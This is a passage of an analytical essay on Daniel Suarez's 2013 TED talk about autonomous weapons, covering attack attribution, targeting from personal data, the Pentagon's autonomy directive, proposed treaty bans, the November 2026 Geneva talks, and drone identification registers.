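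Most of this works without autonomy. Common parts and proxy forces already hide a sender, and a remotely piloted drone can carry false markings as easily as an autonomous one. Autonomy removes the radio link, which investigators might trace, and the pilot, whom they might catch. Removing the pilot probably matters more. Investigators identified the Russian officers suspected of poisoning Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 largely through travel and passport records, and a drone leaves neither. Even in *Kill Decision*, Odin gets his decisive lead by scaring two people involved in the plot into telling him where the scent is made.

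The sender of a real drone attack has often been easy to guess but hard to prove. When drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant in September 2019, Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and within ten days Britain, France and Germany did too. The wreckage pointed to Iranian designs, and United Nations experts later concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack. Iran denied involvement, and no country openly bombed it in response. There were other reasons for restraint, but the episode suggests that a sender can benefit from deniability without being truly anonymous.

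Smaller incidents can leave investigators with less evidence. Drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for about four hours in September 2025, and in the following days Danish police could say only that a capable operator seemed responsible.

Anonymity also has a drawback for the attacker, which Suarez's talk leaves out. Nobody can give in to a demand without knowing who made it. In June 2025 Ukraine launched more than a hundred drones at Russian bomber bases from lorries parked inside Russia. The method was ideal for concealing the sender, but Ukraine announced the operation the same day because it wanted the credit. Anonymous war suits attackers who want to kill a particular person or cause disorder. Suarez had the second kind in mind when he told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that an attack might aim to show that a government cannot protect its people. His fictional arms dealers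 also want disorder, because their sales depend on fear.

### Mass armies and democracy

Suarez thought that autonomous weapons would return power to a small elite, and he supported this with European history. In 1400 armour and castles were so expensive that a small elite could dominate everyone else. Gunpowder made armour and castles obsolete, the number of soldiers began to matter more, and rulers who needed large armies had to share power with the people who served in them. Weapons that need very few people could therefore reverse "a five-century trend toward democracy".

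Some scholars support the central mechanism. John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2016) that elites conceded political rights when they needed large numbers of ordinary people to fight. But the dates are a problem. Brian Downing's *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992) finds nearly the opposite in early modern Europe. Rulers who extracted the money for large gunpowder armies from their own populations, as in Prussia and France, destroyed the assemblies that had limited them. Louis XIV had several hundred thousand soldiers, and France's Estates General did not meet between 1614 and 1789.

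*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, studies thirteen great powers over four centuries. It attributes the rise of mass armies to railways, which could move and feed huge forces, and finds that precision weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century. If this is right, the trend Suarez describes lasted closer to one century than five and began to reverse before his talk. Britain's last conscripts left the forces in 1963 and the United States ended the draft in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers.

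A better argument for Suarez's conclusion is that a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers willing to shoot, and soldiers sometimes refuse where a machine would fire. In Manila in February 1986, troops would not fire on the crowds protecting a group of rebel officers, and Ferdinand Marcos fled the country within days. Suarez came close to this argument in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, where he said that autonomous weapons combined with surveillance could keep an authoritarian government in control despite widespread resistance. This argument doesn't depend on a theory about gunpowder, and the end of conscription is not evidence against it, because volunteers can refuse orders too.

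Cheap drones may not favour the government, however. In the talk Suarez warned both that power would concentrate in very few hands and that rival warlords would undermine the state. Both could happen if each armed group needs fewer people while the number of groups grows, but that would be a different danger from a single all-powerful ruler and would call for different defences. Drones also haven't made soldiers unnecessary so far. Ukraine, which uses drones on a very large scale, lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it was short of soldiers.

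In *Why drones make us nervous*, written five months after the talk, Suarez (2013) treats armed drones as the visible part of a wider change. He argues that narrow AI lets one person, whether a trader, a dictator or a drone builder, carry out their wishes on a huge scale. He had raised this worry about bots in 2008, and here he extends it to weapons.

### Data as a target list

Suarez's other prediction was that people in rich, highly connected societies would be the most vulnerable. Their phones, messages and payments record where they go and whom they know. Software can use these records to map a social group and identify its best-connected members. A marketer would send those people free samples, but a repressive government could kill them, and a protest movement might lose its organisers before most people had heard of it. Suarez argued that critics living abroad would be no safer, because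 cheap drones could reach them there.

States already choose targets partly in this way. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which The Intercept published in 2015, describe an American programme called SKYNET that searched Pakistani phone records for people who moved and communicated like al-Qaeda couriers. It flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job was to travel and meet militants. Because such a method tends to pick out reporters and organisers, it might suit a government hunting its critics, even though an army seeking only combatants would consider those results errors.

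In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets. If the report is accurate, a person remained in the loop but decided very little, which is the danger that the video argument only implied.

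Neither Pakistan nor Gaza supports the claim that rich societies are the most exposed. Both are poor, but their people carry phones, and a stronger power could collect their phone data and fly overhead. Wealthy countries produce more data, but they also have air defences and police. Suarez's warning applies best to people whose own government is the threat, since that government may already hold their records and control the airspace.

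### Shadow Zone

Suarez returns to private robot armies in *Shadow Zone*, due on 30 March 2027. Until then, the only source for its plot is Penguin Random House's description. As nuclear war approaches, millions of people head to a remote valley in New Hampshire after a viral post claims it will escape the fallout. A technology billionaire has already built a luxury bunker there, protected by an "all-seeing artificial intelligence" and autonomous weapons. The billionaire's circle believes that civilisation deserves to collapse and that they alone are fit to rule afterwards. A New York paramedic leads the resistance.

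The essay *Drones are about to upheave society* had already described a future in which "Robot Lords" live behind walls that swarms defend from the starving poor. In 2018 the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff described a private meeting with five wealthy men who were planning for a collapse of society. One had nearly finished his bunker and wanted to know how he would keep control of his guards once money was worthless. The group considered replacing the guards with robots, among other solutions.

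## The proposed ban and the public register of robots

Towards the end of his 2013 TED talk, Suarez called for an international treaty with "a global ban on the development and deployment of killer robots". He also wanted the United States to make permanent a rule its military had adopted seven months earlier, because this could prepare the way for a treaty. To guard against those who would not honour a ban, he proposed a public register that would let any citizen identify nearby robots.

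According to Amara's transcript, Suarez wanted the treaty in place before a devastating attack frightened governments into buying the weapons. He thought the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons had "largely worked", but neither kind of weapon is much like a drone. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industry can produce. Germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own troops, so armies gave up little by renouncing them. Drones are cheap and useful, and Suarez himself said that robotic weapons would "almost certainly be used", which makes a treaty more urgent but also harder to keep.

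### What the American directive required

Suarez told his audience that a November 2012 Pentagon directive had "temporarily effectively banned" autonomous weapons in the American military by requiring a human to be present in all lethal decisions.

The directive contains no such requirement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in a certain valley has exercised some judgment, but the text leaves open whether that is enough. For most purposes, the directive and its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), work as permit systems.

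| Type of weapon | 2012 directive | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects the targets | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| A supervised autonomous weapon defends a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden attack | Ordinary approval, unless it selects humans as targets | Ordinary approval if it attacks only objects; now also covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
| An autonomous weapon uses non-lethal means, such as jamming, against objects | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
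| Any other autonomous weapon | Three senior officials must approve it before development and again before use | The same, with slightly different officials |

A machine that hunts people could therefore enter service if the right officials approved it. In cases of urgent military need, the 2012 text let the deputy defence secretary waive most of the conditions for approval, but never the legal review. Suarez's word "effectively" is partly justified, because few officers would want to take such a weapon through two rounds of review. The directive also directly countered one of the pressures towards autonomy that he describes, by forbidding a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft to choose new targets by itself if it lost its radio link.

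Others made the same mistake. Tom Malinowski, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, wrote in an opinion piece for the organization that the Pentagon still required a "man in the loop". The political science blog Duck of Minerva (2012) quoted an optimistic reading that there would be "no SkyNet", but the blogger doubted that the document was so clear.

Suarez was right that the rule was temporary, since it would have lapsed in November 2022 unless renewed. The 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgment, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out, and an official quoted by DoD ManTech called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision makes it easier for the United States to keep developing and acquiring the weapons. The revision also covers only the Defense Department, and the Harvard Human Rights Clinic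 notes that this excludes the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would need a way to stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets. This is the nearest American policy has come to the permanent rule Suarez wanted, but the draft would make the permit system permanent, with an outright ban only for decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds the funding for the office that would have to test the weapons.

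The administration wants the military to adopt artificial intelligence and uncrewed weapons quickly. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported a presidential order in June, and in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Despite its name, its mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly, and many of these may still have a pilot who approves each attack.

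### Suarez and the campaign

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic had called for a ban in *Losing Humanity*, a report published two days before the directive. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched in London in April 2013, two months before Suarez also called for a ban in his Edinburgh talk.

Suarez had publicly voiced concern about autonomous weapons since *Kill Decision* appeared in 2012. *Swarming Killing Machines*, a page on the Stop Killer Robots campaign's website, directs readers to his *Frankfurter Allgemeine* piece and quotes his complaint that no international legal framework exists for such weapons. Introducing an interview with him in *The Spectator*, Wakefield mentions a presentation to NASA in which he urged people to decide what should be legal before it was too late. These statements, his TED talk and his seat on the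 board of Responsible Robotics make him a public voice sympathetic to the campaign, but there is no sign that he held a post in it or took part in the diplomacy.

The campaign usually argues from law, dignity and accountability, and Malinowski's piece covers all three. He asks whether a machine could tell a fighter from a civilian when neither wears a uniform, or recognise a surrender. He doubts that people would trust it to put a value on a human life. If a machine broke the law, it might be impossible to say whether the programmer, the manufacturer or nobody was to blame.

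Suarez objected to autonomous weapons because they endanger democracy, and they would do so even if they obeyed every law of war. The human rights movement was making this argument before his TED talk. Malinowski, like Suarez, points out that soldiers can refuse to shoot. He cites the Soviet coup leaders of 1991 and Egypt's Hosni Mubarak, and imagines Syria's Bashar al-Assad with drones programmed to fire at any group of more than five people.

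### Would a ban work?

Governments have yet to agree on what a ban would cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said in the Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) that nobody had really fielded an autonomous weapon yet. However, Israel had been selling the Harpy, which fits the usual definition, since the 1990s. Asaro also excluded missile defences because they shoot at missiles, not people.

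In *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*, Intagliata writes that Asaro wants a general requirement of "meaningful human control" over targeting, so that nobody has to list forbidden technologies. The dispute then becomes what counts as "meaningful". For example, the Israeli officers who reportedly rushed through the names Lavender generated were formally in control.

A rule about targets would be clearer. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects nobody can predict, and regulating the rest. The ban would not cover missile defences, but it would cover most of what Suarez feared, since a repressive government would want autonomous weapons mainly to kill its critics. It would not necessarily protect the crew of a tank, because the target could be considered the vehicle rather than the people inside.

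Inspection is a harder problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but counting drones wouldn't show which ones need a pilot's approval to attack, and a software update can change that. The Korean sniper stations in Suarez's talk pose the same problem. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that investigators check records of attacks instead. For each strike, an army would store what the operator saw and ordered, and keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the file elsewhere. If someone later altered the file, it would no longer match the fingerprint. This would expose altered records, but not ones invented from the start, and it wouldn't help when nobody admits to the attack.

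Some governments would cheat on a ban or never sign it. Suarez conceded that autocracies and criminals "undoubtedly will" automate war, and hoped only that killer robots would stay fictional "for democracies at least". According to Scientific American's *Could Drones Make the Decision to Kill on Their Own?*, he considers the weapons virtually inevitable. A ban on these terms achieves little as a military defence. It could even leave a democracy worse off, because its drones would depend on a radio link and could face drones that need none. Suarez did not explain how a democracy should cope with this.

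But much of his fear was about what the weapons would do to the country that owned them. A ban that only democracies obeyed would still prevent an elected leader from acquiring a force that never refuses an order. It would also keep respectable manufacturers out of the business, which might make the weapons scarcer and less reliable.

The 1997 landmine treaty shows both what a weapons ban can achieve and its limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. Then Russia laid mines across Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because they no longer felt safe observing it next to Russia. A ban on autonomous drones would probably be harder to maintain, because the parts are ordinary commercial goods and anyone can copy the software.

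A ban might also lead to more civilian deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, since they don't panic or take revenge and need not shoot first to protect themselves. Malinowski replied that machines able to kill would be built well before machines with anything like a conscience, and that an unscrupulous government could switch off the ethical controls. His first point depends on the state of technology, which has advanced quickly since 2012. If machines become better than soldiers at recognising civilians, the legal case for a ban gets weaker but Suarez's gets stronger, because a repressive government would want a drone that can kill an opposition organiser without hurting bystanders.

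### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Thirteen years after the talk, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed the weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention make decisions by consensus. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, so the convention's review conference that November was the obvious occasion. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations.

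Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then suggested five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*. Magnus Løvold, whose organisation, Lex International, wants binding rules, gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

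A group of experts will now work on this undefined instrument and report in 2028. Any country can still block it. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while conceding that it might fall short. She has a point, because every member has agreed to work on some kind of text, but the agreed wording doesn't oblige any of them to give up a weapon.

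Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, Stanciuc writes. This weakens Suarez's fallback position, because most of these countries are democracies, which he hoped would hold back. South Korea is also where he found his example of sniper stations.

Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as Løvold recommends. Canada and its allies did this with landmines after talks under the same convention disappointed them in 1996, and they had a treaty within two years. A treaty made this way could be strict because Russia and the United States could not veto it, but neither would have to join.

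It is unclear whether Suarez still backs a ban. He discussed autonomous weapons with TWiT on 12 November 2026, a few days before the conference opened, but the published description doesn't mention a treaty. The armed robots in *Shadow Zone* suggest that he still thinks the weapons are dangerous, though he could think so and have given up on banning them.

### A number plate for every robot

"No robot should have an expectation of privacy in a public place," Suarez said. Under his second proposal, every drone and robot would leave the factory with a cryptographically signed identity, like a car's number plate. An app would show citizens which machines were moving around them and which had passed earlier. Cities would use sensors and unarmed "civic drones" to look for rogue machines and alert people to them. In a few high-security places, civic drones might snare an intruder and drag it away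 for bomb disposal. He compared the arrangement to an immune system.

The manufacturer could sign each machine's number with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody else could make up a valid signed number. But a second drone could record one and replay it, so each machine would also need its own secret key, locked in a chip, to sign a fresh message every second or so.

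Part of Suarez's proposal now exists. Since September 2023, American Remote ID rules have required most registered drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position and speed, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. European rules for many drones followed in January 2024. Anyone nearby can pick up the signals with a phone, though only the authorities can match the number to an owner. The American rules don't require a cryptographic signature. The signals travel only a short distance, so there is no public national map or history of flights. Regulators had proposed sending the data over the internet as well, but dropped the idea.

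Unsigned broadcasts are easy to abuse. In 2023 German researchers examined drones made by DJI, the largest drone manufacturer. DJI's own identification system revealed the pilot's position to anyone with the right receiver, and security flaws made it possible to change a drone's serial number.

An attacker could more easily build a drone that broadcasts nothing, like those in *Kill Decision*. The register can't identify such a drone, but it can make the drone stand out. Suppose one is flying over a city among 1,000 lawful drones, ten of which have faulty transmitters. If radar and cameras detect every aircraft, the register lets police narrow their search from 1,001 drones to the eleven that aren't broadcasting properly.

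That is useful, but it depends on the sensors and may leave little time to act. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers a mile in under two minutes. Detection also doesn't reveal who sent the drone. European rules were already in force when drones closed Copenhagen airport in 2025, but the police could not name an operator. An attacker might even steal a key from a delivery company's drone and use its signature to help frame the company, as the arms dealers in the novel frame Pakistan.

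The public history could also expose people's movements, because Suarez wanted the app to include autonomous vehicles, many of which carry passengers. Earlier in the same talk, he had listed transportation data among the records that make people easy to target. Even if a robot has no right to privacy, a list of everywhere a driverless car has stopped would be very useful to someone hunting its owner. Showing the public only live traffic and keeping the history under court control would remove much of the danger.

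### *Influx* and the people who enforce the rules

Both proposals need somebody to restrict technology, and Suarez's next novel, *Influx* (2014), is about a secret American agency that does this badly. The Bureau of Technology Control has hidden inventions such as fusion power for decades, on the grounds that they would throw society into chaos. Its officials use the inventions themselves, and the government that created the bureau can no longer control it. When the physicist Jon Grady invents a device that can reflect gravity, the bureau abducts him, and it imprisons him when he refuses to work for it.

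Suarez did not draw this comparison in the TED talk, which came out before the novel. A treaty differs from the bureau in that governments would debate it in public, and it would forbid a kind of weapon without locking up inventors. The two are similar in their exceptions, because a state that enforces a ban has good reasons to study the forbidden weapons and may be tempted to keep a few. The nuclear treaty that Suarez praised allows five countries to have the bomb, and the Pentagon's directive has never applied to the CIA.

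The register has the same weakness, because whoever runs it can watch everyone else's machines and leave out their own. Suarez's wording, "each robot and drone", would include those of the police and the intelligence services, but the American Remote ID rules already leave out the armed forces.
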